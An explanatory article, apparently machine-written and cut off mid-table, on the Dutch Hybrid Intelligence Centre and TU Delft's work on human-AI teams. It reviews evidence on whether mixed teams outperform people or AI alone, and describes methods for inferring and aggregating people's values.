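# TU Delft and the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre on human-AI collaboration

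## The programme, its aims and Delft's part in it

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that works with people instead of replacing them. Six universities founded it: Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and the universities of Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Its researchers come from machine learning, robotics, linguistics, psychology, law and ethics, and have public funding for ten years. They define hybrid intelligence as combining human and machine intelligence to reach goals neither could reach alone.

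Catholijn Jonker, a computer scientist, is the leading figure at Delft. She heads its Interactive Intelligence group and has led the Centre since 2025. She and her Delft colleagues have worked on three ideas that the programme depends on and that an outsider can reasonably doubt: that people and AI achieve more together than apart, that AI can find out what people value, and that people can keep control of AI by reflecting and explaining together with it.

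### Funding, partners and leadership

The money comes from Gravitation, a scheme in which the Dutch education ministry pays groups of leading researchers to work together on fundamental questions for a decade. At the end of August 2019 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) announced six new awards, worth about €113 million in total. TU Delft's *EEMCS active in three new Gravitation programmes* (2019) lists €19.0 million for Hybrid Intelligence, with VU Amsterdam as the main applicant. Jonker's CV on LinkedIn, *Catholijn Jonker* (2021), lists €41.9 million alongside the subsidy, presumably the total budget including the universities' own contributions.

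The programme runs from 2020 to 2029, according to Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre*. The University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence* says that Twente, the seventh university, joined as an associate partner in 2021. That is probably why TNO's *Time setter story* (2026), a profile of a researcher at the Dutch applied research organisation, says the Centre has seven universities rather than six.

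Published accounts differ on who leads the Centre, mostly because they date from different years. Together they indicate that Frank van Harmelen, professor of AI at VU Amsterdam, led the programme through roughly its first half and that Jonker took over in mid-2025. Van Harmelen was the main applicant in 2019, and Ammodo's interview *Frank van Harmelen* describes him as the Centre's director since 2020. Twente's page still names him as leader. Jonker was vice-coordinator in 2021. In July 2025, a research group at VU Amsterdam reported in its news that she was joining the university for one day a week "to lead the Hybrid Intelligence Center". Her speaker's biography for the September 2025 keynote *Hybrid Human-AI Intelligence to Strengthen the Reflective and Learning Capacity of Organisations* calls her the Centre's coordinator.

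### Jonker and her Delft colleagues

Jonker's 1994 doctorate at Utrecht was on logic programming, in which a program consists of logical rules from which the computer derives conclusions. Such programs ordinarily treat whatever they cannot prove as false, and Jonker studied ways to include explicit statements that something is false. After a postdoctoral post in Bern, which 4TU.Ethics' *Catholijn Jonker* mentions, she worked at VU Amsterdam until 2004 on reasoning components that interact and on meta-level reasoning, or reasoning about reasoning.

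During this period Jonker joined the research community around agents. In this field, an agent is a software system or robot that perceives its situation and chooses actions towards a goal. A multi-agent system contains several agents, which have to coordinate, compete or bargain. Jonker came to specialise in bargaining. As a professor in Nijmegen from 2004, she studied how people make decisions during negotiations, and she continued this work when she moved to Delft in September 2006. In 2007 she received a personal grant of €1.5 million for software that supports human negotiators, which became the Pocket Negotiator. Since 2017 she has also held a part-time chair in explainable AI in Leiden.

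Work on negotiation is good preparation for hybrid intelligence, because a program that advises a negotiator has to work out what that person wants, estimate what the other side wants and give reasons for the offer it recommends, while the person still makes the decision. ACM SIGAI's award citation, *Catholijn Jonker (2024 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* (2024), singles out Jonker's models of the cognitive processes in negotiation and teamwork. It also credits her with starting the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition and advancing research on value-sensitive and responsible AI.

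Jonker likes to explain the programme by comparing it to a shepherd with a sheepdog that makes the shepherd better at herding. In a TU Delft profile from the programme's first year, she describes the Delft contribution as the dialogue between person and machine. Each must be able to explain its thinking to the other and learn from the exchange. The relationship also has to last, and she notes that coaching software of the time held people's attention for a few weeks at most. The sheepdog comparison is slightly flattering, because a shepherd already knows where the sheep should go, while people disagree about what the goal should be on the problems the programme's founders had in view, such as climate change and scarce resources.

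Those founders set out their plans in Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, and six of the authors besides Jonker gave TU Delft as their affiliation:

- Hayley Hung studies how machines can perceive social behaviour. She has argued for wearable sensors and other signals that still work in real settings, where a camera seldom gets a clear view of every face.
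- Mark Neerincx, who also works at TNO, designs what he calls "ePartners", agents that support people's performance, health and resilience. His profile as a speaker at VALE 2026 adds a recurring interest in how agents can represent, learn and reason about human values.
- Frans Oliehoek works on planning and learning in teams of agents that each see only part of the situation.
- Virginia Dignum, Birna van Riemsdijk and Aimee van Wynsberghe brought expertise in norms, responsible AI and the ethics of technology. By the time the paper appeared Dignum had a chair at Umeå in Sweden, and van Riemsdijk was at Twente, where she is now the contact for the programme.

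Three more Delft researchers matter for the later work. Pradeep Murukannaiah has worked with Jonker on analysing public opinion. With two colleagues, they wrote a 2024 paper on how well automatic summaries of a debate keep the diversity of its arguments (Leiden University, *Catholijn Jonker*). Luciano Cavalcante Siebert works on values and on meaningful human control, which requires that a system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and that its behaviour can be traced to people who understand it morally. Myrthe Tielman studies trust and justification in teams of people and agents. She and Davide Dell'Anna of Utrecht supervise a doctoral project on agents that learn a team's norms and use them to justify their actions or to ask a teammate for a justification (Utrecht University, *PhD Position in Justifications in Human-AI Teams for Hybrid Intelligence*, 2025).

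### The case for augmenting people

Akata and colleagues define hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and achieves goals "unreachable by either humans or machines alone". This definition includes both a choice about what AI should be for and a factual claim about what people and machines can achieve together, and people can agree with the choice while doubting the claim.

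Members of the programme have also made stronger and weaker versions of the claim. The University of Groningen's *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019) gives the aim as hybrid teams that perform better than people or computers separately, which is easier to achieve than a goal that neither could reach alone. The abstract of Jonker's 2025 keynote promises better solutions than either could find alone, but only for knowledge-intensive work in changing contexts, which makes the claim narrower and easier to test than the 2020 definition.

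The 2020 paper supports the choice by arguing that societies face problems of a new scale, such as pandemics and climate change, and that people are badly equipped for them because they handle probabilities poorly, favour the short term and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Machines that challenge this thinking would help. The paper adds that people do not want to be ruled by machines, or to swap human biases for those of machines.

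They also worry that users could easily overestimate the very narrow range within which the AI of 2020 matched or beat experts, and use a system for something it could not do. Human experts therefore had to stay in the loop. They believe developers had already contributed to fake news, ethnic and religious violence, and the manipulation of elections by releasing systems without designing them for values such as fairness, accountability and transparency.

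Part of the paper's case is that people and machines have complementary strengths. It credits machines with pattern recognition and optimisation, and people with general world knowledge, common sense, collaboration and the ability to explain themselves. This part of the case has aged fastest. As recently as 2025, van Harmelen said in VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?* that AI could not form new hypotheses or design experiments, but AI systems have since done both. If machines keep acquiring the skills the paper attributes to people, the argument from complementary strengths gets weaker. The argument that people should not be ruled by machines does not depend on people being better at anything, so it is unaffected.

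A value is an abstract motivation, such as safety or freedom, that people use to justify opinions and actions. Two people who both value safety and freedom may still disagree about a curfew because they weigh the two differently. In most writing on AI safety, alignment means that an AI system acts in accordance with human intentions or values, and Akata and colleagues use it in this sense when they blame present harms on a "lack of alignment with human values". Others in the programme use the word more broadly. Leiden University's project page describes people and agents negotiating and aligning their goals and intentions, so both may have to change them. A vacancy at VU Amsterdam, Magnet.me's *PostDoc in Hybrid Intelligence* (2026), applies the word to world models. Before a person and an agent can collaborate, they need to know whether they are talking about the same objects in the same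 place at the same time, but an agent could meet that requirement and still act against its partner's values.

### Four research questions

The agenda divides the work into four lines, which the programme abbreviates as CARE: collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable.

The overall question for collaboration is how to build AI that works in synergy with people. More specifically, Akata and colleagues ask which models of negotiation, agreement, planning and delegation suit teams of people and agents, and how to design a computational theory of mind that lets an agent plan joint work. Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others believe and want. Its second-order form also covers what others believe about one's own plans, as in "She thinks that I plan to go right". Software that divides tasks among agents existed well before 2020, but Akata and colleagues doubt that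 it carries over to mixed teams, because people react differently from agents to unexpected events and do not always accept orders from a machine.

Agents need to be adaptive and keep learning after their release because teams, tasks and preferences change. One research question is how an agent can adjust to a change in a user's preferences or in its surroundings without relearning everything. Another is how a learning system can respect legal, ethical and safety constraints that people have written down as explicit rules. The authors see a tension between adaptivity and both safety and explainability. A system that keeps changing may become unsafe, and its decisions are harder to explain because each explanation requires knowing what state the system was in at the time.

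On responsibility, the researchers ask how developers can include ethical, legal and societal considerations in the development process, and what concerns arise once a system can reason about the ethical consequences of its own actions. They consider the second subject, machine ethics, more controversial. One method they describe is to program a well-known moral theory into the agent. Another is to let users tell the system their norms and values while it is running, which they justify by noting that the right way to support someone depends heavily on context. This second method only works if the system can find out what a person values.

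The programme's researchers want to know how to fit an explanation to the recipient's needs and abilities, and how to evaluate its quality and strength. They borrow from research on how people explain things to each other. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect to hear one or two causes from a long chain, and they fit their own explanations to what they think the listener already believes. A full technical trace of a neural network does none of this. People should also explain their goals and strategies to the agent.

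The agenda's health care scenario combines the four. A robot dog accompanies a teenager with leukaemia day and night during several long hospital stays. The dog answers simple questions about diet and the daily schedule itself. It passes harder medical questions to a staff member, chosen by discipline, available knowledge and rapport with the patient. It explains medical terms and remembers which ones it has explained. It also monitors the teenager's mood and advises the specialists on the patient's psychological well-being.

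Almost every step in this scenario raises a research problem. The dog has to identify which questions are simple, and a mistake could do harm. A teenager may not want every bad mood reported to the doctors, so someone has to weigh privacy against health. The authors present the scenario as a preliminary picture of what future systems may look like, though they cite early versions of parts of it. One study, co-authored by Neerincx, tested how a robot can get acquainted with a child. Among the 75 children who took part, aged 8 to 11, some of the robot's behaviours worked substantially better than others.

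### What the programme has done since

Most of the staff budget goes to young researchers. In 2020 van Harmelen wrote in Amsterdam Data Science's *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence* that he expected the Centre to employ more than 50 doctoral students and postdocs over its ten years. An early vacancy, VU Amsterdam's *Why build AI systems that replace people*, mentions 27 such positions, and a later one, AcademicTransfer's *PostDoc in Hybrid Intelligence*, mentions about 30. If these are separate rounds, the programme is on track to meet its target. According to the University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023), the first group had nearly finished by December 2023 and recruitment of the second was under way. VU Amsterdam was still hiring in the spring of 2026.

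The same article describes one of the early results. Bart Verheij and the doctoral student Cor Steging, both at Groningen, wrote a formal model of the Dutch legal rule that defines a tort, a wrong for which someone can claim damages. They used the model to generate example cases and trained a machine-learning system on them. Because they had built the model themselves, they could check whether the system had learned the rule. The system mostly gave the right answers but had not learned the rule's structure. Anyone who looked only at its score would have thought that it understood the law. Verheij concluded that such systems cannot yet work by themselves and need people in the loop. The result supports that conclusion for the kind of model they trained, but it does not by itself show that a person in the loop would notice the wrong reasons behind a system's answers.

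Other projects are closer to application. A 2025 account from VU Amsterdam describes lifestyle advice for people with diabetes that also involves their doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and a camera for microsurgeons in Rotterdam that is meant to understand medical language. Researchers at Groningen vary how much information a computer player has about its opponent or teammate in a video game, and find that it plays better when it has more information about its opponent.

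The programme also started a conference, Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI), first held in Amsterdam in 2022 and then in Munich, Malmö and, in June 2025, Pisa. Jonker co-wrote one of the Pisa papers, *Towards Hybrid Intelligence in Learning Organizations* (2025). The fifth edition took place in Brussels from 6 to 10 July 2026, and HHAI's *Call for papers* kept close to the language of the 2020 agenda, which aimed to amplify human intelligence instead of replacing it. Some of the workshops dealt with how collaboration goes wrong. Tielman co-organised one on trust between people and AI, as CERTAIN (2026) reports. Another, which VU Amsterdam's *Chiara, Giacomo and Tommaso at HHAI 2026* (2026) describes, was about frictional design, in which interfaces deliberately make it a little harder to accept a machine's answer so that people rely on it only when they should.

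These accounts of progress come almost entirely from people inside the programme. VU Amsterdam reported in 2025 that other scientists had cited the 2020 agenda hundreds of times, and van Harmelen partly credits the paper for the subject's momentum. The citations are good evidence that the subject caught on, but little evidence of whether the systems work. NWO commissioned an outside evaluation, Dialogic's *Evaluatie van het Zwaartekrachtprogramma*, but it covered the whole Gravitation scheme, with its 38 consortia and €850 million. Dialogic assessed the scheme's effectiveness, efficiency and relevance and found it a unique way to fund large, curiosity-driven research over a long period, but this favourable verdict doesn't show how well any one consortium has done.

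## Whether people and AI achieve more together than apart

The programme's main factual claim is that a team of people and AI can outperform either working alone. Team gain is the amount by which the team outperforms the better of the two. This is a stricter test than comparing the team with the person alone. A person will usually do better with a good AI system than without it, but the system might have done better still by itself.

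### Why a team might do better

Akata and colleagues start from human teams, which solve harder problems than any member could alone because they pool different skills. They argue that a team of people and AI should have more to pool because their strengths are complementary. The early successes they list are negotiation, planning and "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as one side. In February 2026, Davide Dell'Anna still made the claim in full, promising "superior outcomes than either the human or the AI operating in isolation" in Thriving on Overload's *Davide Dell’Anna on hybrid intelligence, guidelines for human-AI teams, calibrating trust*.

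A person and an AI system can do better together than either does alone, even if one is less accurate, as long as they make different mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people alone classified 81% of bird images correctly and an AI system alone 73%. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would be correct for about 95% of the images (1 − 0.19 × 0.27). People who could see the AI's answers reached 90%, nine percentage points more than people alone.

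The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out.

### Interdependence analysis

A team benefits from its members' different skills only if someone works out who should do what and where one member should help another. Designers can do this with interdependence analysis, also called co-activity analysis, in which they record for each subtask what each team member can do alone, can do with help or cannot do. The method is part of coactive design, an approach to human-robot teamwork that Matthew Johnson developed with Jonker in his doctoral work at Delft.

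Suppose a nurse and a robot have to bring a patient a medicine from a locked cupboard. The designers first split the task into subtasks. They then rate how well each member could do each subtask, and what help the other could give. Their ratings might look like this:

| Subtask | Robot | Nurse | Possible help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the cupboard | Cannot do it | Can do it alone | None from the robot |
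| Pick the right packet | Can do it, but sometimes misreads a label | Can do it, but sometimes slips when tired | Each can check the other's choice |
| Carry it to the bed | Can do it if the corridor is clear | Can do it alone | The nurse can clear the way |

Next, the designers look for places where one member depends on the other. The robot cannot start until the nurse has unlocked the cupboard, so the team has to plan for that. Checking the packet is optional, but it makes the delivery more reliable.

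The last step is to turn these dependencies into requirements. The nurse needs to know when the robot will arrive at the cupboard. To check the packet, the nurse also needs to see which label the robot has read and be able to stop the robot if the label is wrong. A designer who gave the unlocking to the nurse and the rest to the robot would have missed this check, which is the pair's best chance of being more reliable than either alone.

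Akata and colleagues consider the approach proven because a team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used it and came second in a robotics challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. That is encouraging, but the team surely differed from its rivals in more than its design method. The ratings also go out of date as the robot improves. Once it can open the cupboard and read every label correctly, the table will no longer show any gain from teamwork.

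### The argument-mining study

*A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining* (van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues, including Jonker and Murukannaiah, 2024) is the best source in the Delft work for measured results on a real task. Argument mining means finding the arguments in a body of text. In the spring of 2020, Dutch citizens commented on proposals to relax COVID-19 restrictions. The researchers who advised the government had a month for the whole exercise and analysed less than 8% of the written feedback.

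Van der Meer and colleagues used the comments on three of the proposals: letting young people meet in small groups, lifting all restrictions for people who were immune, and reopening hospitality and entertainment. This gave them 36,781 comments, which they translated into English by machine. Their method, HyEnA, splits the work into three phases:

1. Five crowd workers per proposal each read 51 comments and write down every new argument they find. Software chooses the comments. It looks for ones that differ as much as possible in meaning from what the person has already seen, and picks the most clearly argued of these.
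2. Other crowd workers judge whether two arguments mean the same thing. The software uses their answers to label other pairs automatically, which saves about 60% of the comparisons, and then groups similar arguments.
3. ChatGPT writes one argument to represent each group.

The automated baseline was ArgKP, a 2020 system that selects well-formed comments as candidate arguments and matches the other comments to them. The human baseline was the original analysis, in which six experts read the comments of 2,237 participants.

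Coverage is the share of comments that a method links to an argument. On the 765 comments that HyEnA's readers saw, coverage averaged 0.34 for HyEnA and 0.16 for ArgKP. Precision is the share of those links that are correct, as judged here by a majority of crowd workers. Van der Meer and colleagues report an average precision of 0.80 for HyEnA and 0.56 for ArgKP. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 0.765 for the full HyEnA method and 0.789 without the ChatGPT phase, so that last step may have lowered precision slightly, but both figures are well above ArgKP's.

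The coverage result makes HyEnA look somewhat better than it is, because its own software had picked those 765 comments for their variety. When coverage was measured on all the comments each method had processed, ArgKP did better on the immunity proposal, where many people had repeated the same objections. But the result on the varied set still matters to a policymaker who wants to hear unusual arguments as well as popular ones.

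HyEnA also did well compared with the experts, finding 25 of the 30 arguments on their lists and 10 that they did not have. Its readers saw 765 comments, while the experts saw an estimated 3,000. This reduced the reading but not necessarily the total work, since crowd workers also had to judge 3,302 pairs of arguments, with several people judging each pair.

These results show a clear gain over one automated system, but they don't establish that people and AI achieve more together than apart. The experts had not linked their arguments to individual comments, so nobody could calculate their coverage or precision. The researchers also didn't let a large language model do the whole job. They thought one would probably do better than ArgKP, but worried that it would invent arguments or misrepresent minorities. For anyone choosing a method in 2026, the relevant alternative is a current language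 model.

### A quality model for teams

Many of the same people have also tried to define what makes a good hybrid team. In *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams*, Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2026) asked 50 hybrid intelligence researchers whether the properties of effective human teams also suit teams that include AI. Important properties included boundedness (it is clear who belongs to the team), interdependence, competency, purposefulness, initiative, normativity (the team has norms and follows them) and effectiveness. Dell'Anna and colleagues used the results to build a quality model with seven main attributes, which they refined into 16 more specific ones.

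They then ran competitions in which people used the model to imagine hybrid teams at work, and collected 48 scenarios. In HI Comp (2024), for example, entrants described what could go wrong if a team lacked at least one of the attributes, and rated the attributes' effect on the outcome from 1 to 5.

The competitions tested whether the attributes are relevant and whether designers understand them, but not whether teams with these attributes perform better. No team carried out a task, and the entrants made up the outcomes they scored. Metzger (2026) points out in *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* that measuring collaboration means letting a team do the work and observing how it performs.

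### What happens on average

Researchers outside the programme have often tested whether people and AI achieve more together than apart, and on average the results count against that claim. For a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 separate results.

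To compare tasks as different as classifying images and writing code, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the team's average score minus that of the better member alone, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. The average *g* was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so teams did worse on average than their better member alone. AI did help people, since teams outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.64.

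Whether people or the AI performed better alone made a large difference. The team gained 0.46 over the people when the people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. In a second task in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, for example, people alone spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the team only 69%. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right about 88% of the time, leaving the team plenty of room to do better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

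People can also misjudge what the AI's advice adds. Even a very capable assistant can lower accuracy if the person doesn't realise that it is telling them something they already know, according to WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about an MIT study from November 2026.

Vaccaro and colleagues left out of their meta-analysis tasks that a person or an AI system can only do with the other's help, because they needed a score for each working alone. The 2020 definition of hybrid intelligence is about goals of this kind. The average result therefore counts against the weaker claim that mixed teams do better on ordinary tasks, but does not test the more ambitious claim that they can reach such goals.

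### Whether people had a chance to learn

A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development thinks the average is too pessimistic. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which the institute announced in October 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers to see whether participants could have learned when to rely on the AI. In most cases they could not. The typical study had one session, 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on the right answer. Only 10 of the 74 gave feedback in any condition.

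Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback, and looked separately at studies in which the AI explained its advice:

| Results compared | Number of results | Team gain (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

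The pattern is plausible because an explanation can make wrong advice persuasive, and people need to see the right answers to learn how far to trust the advice. But the positive figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero. There is stronger evidence that explanations without feedback are associated with a loss. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about the studies that gave feedback could explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge this and ask for experiments that would settle the question.

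In three studies with data on individual trials, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Following a better AI more closely reduces the team's loss, but the team gains only if people also recognise when the AI is wrong.

In Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, says that chatbots could make learning easier by giving people personal feedback, but can't replace independent feedback because their answers can be wrong. He also warns that people may lose skills by handing over mental work.

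Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found such an effect in randomised trials with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. AI help improved results on mathematics and reading tasks at first. After about ten minutes, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Berger and colleagues studied a different kind of learning, but people who can no longer do a task themselves will find it hard to check an AI's work on it.

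### What AI progress does to the argument

By late 2026, AI does much expert work with little help, which weakens the 2020 case for complementary skills. For example, in *AutoAnalysis*, the follow-up to the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents screen 15,495 records, assess the 2,403 papers that passed and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An agent based on another developer's model also checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. By contrast, the earlier argument-mining study needed crowd workers to read comments of a few sentences.

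The new analysis covers only generative AI, and this more capable AI has so far not turned the average loss into a gain. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they trailed the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Excluding the outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20.

Gains will probably become harder to achieve as AI improves. On a task with right and wrong answers, a team can improve on its better member by at most that member's error rate. A person could in principle add 27 percentage points to an AI system that is right 73% of the time, but only one point to a system that is right 99% of the time, and the team loses accuracy each time the person wrongly overrules the AI. As AI improves, it will also become the better member on more tasks, and the 2024 analysis found the losses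 on tasks of that kind.

The programme's best reply is that most of these experiments tested a poor way of working together. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did significantly better, relative to their better member, than teams that did not. This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Still, it favours the approach behind interdependence analysis, which looks for complementary skills one subtask at a time. A person who is worse at the whole job may still be better at part of it, though there will be fewer such parts as AI improves.

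### Better results and human involvement

People might want to stay involved in a decision even if they add nothing to the result. RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?* describes a November 2026 paper that separates what an AI system can do from the role it should be allowed to play, including who remains accountable.

The new evidence addresses the Dutch programme's claim that mixed teams perform better. It cannot test the programme's other claim, that people should not be ruled by machines, or settle who should decide on a lockdown. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation even where the AI would score higher. Taking part can also benefit people in ways that a performance score doesn't measure. Several crowd workers in the argument-mining study said that reading other people's comments had made them more sympathetic to the commenters' concerns. A language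 model might have produced a better list of arguments, but the workers would not have gained this understanding of their fellow citizens if it had done the reading for them.

Some arguments for involving people do depend on performance, such as the common one that a person will catch the AI's mistakes. In the hotel-review task, people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Where that happens, catching mistakes is not a reason to keep a person involved. Anyone who still wants a human to decide, perhaps for accountability, has to accept more mistakes.

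## Whether AI can find out what people value

The argument-mining study sorted Dutch citizens' comments on lockdown rules. A policymaker might also want to know which values lay behind them, since the same conflict between safety and freedom will come up in later decisions. An agent that acts for one person also needs to know that person's values.

In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) divide value inference, the task of finding out what people value, into three steps. Identification finds the values that matter in a context. Estimation works out each person's value preferences, meaning the relative importance they give those values in that context. Aggregation combines these preferences into one result for the group.

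The lead author, Enrico Liscio, wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject at Delft under Jonker and Murukannaiah. The group doubts that asking people directly what they value works, because questionnaire answers are often incomplete and hypothetical and do not match what people do. It prefers to combine people's choices with the reasons they give for them.

### Identifying the relevant values

Psychologists have drawn up lists of values meant to apply everywhere. Shalom Schwartz's list has ten, including security, tradition and self-direction. Liscio (2024), in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, argues that such lists are too general for practical decisions. In energy planning, for example, residents probably find it easier to weigh landscape preservation against energy independence than security against self-direction, and their answer is more useful to the planner.

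Axies, Liscio's method for finding context-specific values, starts from a large collection of opinions on a subject. A few people first work separately. Software shows each person one opinion at a time, and they name any value they see behind it and add some keywords. As in the argument-mining study, the software picks opinions unlike those already seen, but it also avoids ones close to the values the person has already listed. Each person stops when new opinions no longer change their list.

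The group then merges its lists. The software presents the most similar pair of values first, and the group decides whether to combine the two, reword them or leave them alone. Finally, the group writes down what holding each value means in practice.

Two groups of three people tried Axies on 59,461 comments from the COVID-19 consultation and 3,221 comments on energy policy. Two policy experts rated the resulting values as significantly more useful than Schwartz's for decisions on the same subject. In another test, 72 crowd workers labelled opinions with values from one of the lists. Those with an Axies list found more values and agreed with each other more, but agreement was low with every list. The workers also found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy ones.

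The two groups produced different lists. One group's energy values included distrust and representation, while the other's included inevitability and a free market economy. Every value overlapped with at least one on the other group's list, but this is a weak test because two values counted as overlapping if a single opinion fitted both.

All six annotators were highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands. The citizens took part only through their comments. Liscio also did not test Axies against the same procedure done without the software, so the experiments can't show how much the AI contributed.

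### Estimating each person's preferences

In April and May 2020, the Frisian municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents what they found important for future energy policy. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options. On average, they gave 29 points to the municipality taking the lead, 22 to residents doing it themselves and only 5 to becoming a major energy supplier. Of these, 876 also explained at least one of their choices, which produced 3,229 written motivations.

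Four annotators found 18 values in the motivations. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations for that option mentioned it.

For example, a resident might give 10 points to municipal leadership, 20 to residents doing it themselves, 30 to the market, 20 to large-scale generation in a few places and 20 to becoming a major supplier. Each value's score is the sum of the points given to the options it is relevant to. Cost-effectiveness gets 100, cooperation 80, nature and landscape 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30.

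The researchers compared five ways of turning such data into a ranking:

- C uses only the choices and ranks the values by these scores.
- M uses only the motivations and counts how often the resident mentions each value.
- TB starts from the choices. If two values tie and the resident mentions only one of them, it puts that one first.
- MC lets motivations override choices. If the resident explains an option with a lower-ranked value and doesn't mention a higher-ranked one, the higher-ranked value no longer counts for that option.
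- MO compares motivations with each other. If the resident explains one option with leadership and another with self-determination, each value stops counting for the option that the resident explained with the other.

They also combined MO, MC and TB, in that order. Suppose the resident in the example writes only one motivation, explaining the 20 points for residents doing it themselves purely in terms of cooperation. MC takes those points away from cost-effectiveness, which drops to 80 and ties with cooperation. TB then puts cooperation first because the resident mentioned it.

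The researchers let people's stated motivations override their choices because they adopt the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view of valuing. On this view, someone who values privacy treats effects on privacy as reasons for or against an action. So if people weigh their values before they choose, those values should appear in the reasons they give.

### How well the estimates match human judgement

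Two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and motivations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person, without seeing the software's estimates. The researchers picked the pairs of values at random from those on which the methods disagreed.

The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. Both gave a judgement on 269 of the same comparisons and agreed on 122 (45%). Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247. If two informed readers disagree this often, a few sentences and a division of points may not be enough to reveal a person's priorities.

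On the comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. M and MC also did much better than choices alone, while MO did slightly worse. The combined method was only slightly better than M, so the points added little once the software had the motivations.

The choices-only method was a weak baseline. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so the method always scored it 100 and ranked it first for everyone, however they divided their points. The evaluators had also read the motivations, so matching them shows that a method ranks people's values much as an informed outsider would. Nobody asked the residents whether the rankings inferred for them were right, which Liscio and colleagues agree would be the most effective test.

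### Asking people about conflicts

If a resident's points conflict with their stated motivations, the software may have misinterpreted the motivations, or the resident may really be inconsistent. Liscio and colleagues want an agent to check with the resident. Since questioning everyone would take too much of people's time, their disambiguation strategy starts with the participants whose value rankings differ most when estimated from choices alone and from motivations alone. The agent asks them whether it has identified the values in their motivations correctly. Their answers help train the language model that labels everyone else's motivations.

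The researchers simulated this process, using the annotators' existing labels as the participants' answers. They first trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, on the motivations of 10% of the participants and then added another 5% in each round. Their strategy did not work substantially better than choosing participants at random or choosing the motivations for which the model's predictions were least certain. With all three approaches, the model came close to its best performance after training on about 30% of the motivations.

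One likely reason is that the strategy kept selecting people who had written little. Their motivations-only rankings consist mostly of ties, which makes them look very different from the rankings based on points, but these people have few labels to correct.

The model's mistakes had a limited effect on the final rankings. When the researchers replaced the annotators' labels with those of a fully trained model, the rankings changed on average by slightly less than one swap of neighbouring values. This result is a best case, however, because the model had been trained on the same motivations.

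### Combining many people's preferences

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, treat aggregation as finding the result that is closest to everyone's preferences. If person *i* gives a value the weight *xᵢ*, they look for the group weight *s* that minimises

(Σ |*xᵢ* − *s*|ᵖ)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1, the formula minimises the total distance between the group's weight and each person's weight, which is called the utilitarian rule. As *p* grows, large disagreements count for more, and when *p* is infinite, the formula minimises only the largest distance. This egalitarian rule protects the person furthest from the result.

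Suppose four people give privacy a weight of 0.2 and a fifth gives it 1.0:

| Group weight | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
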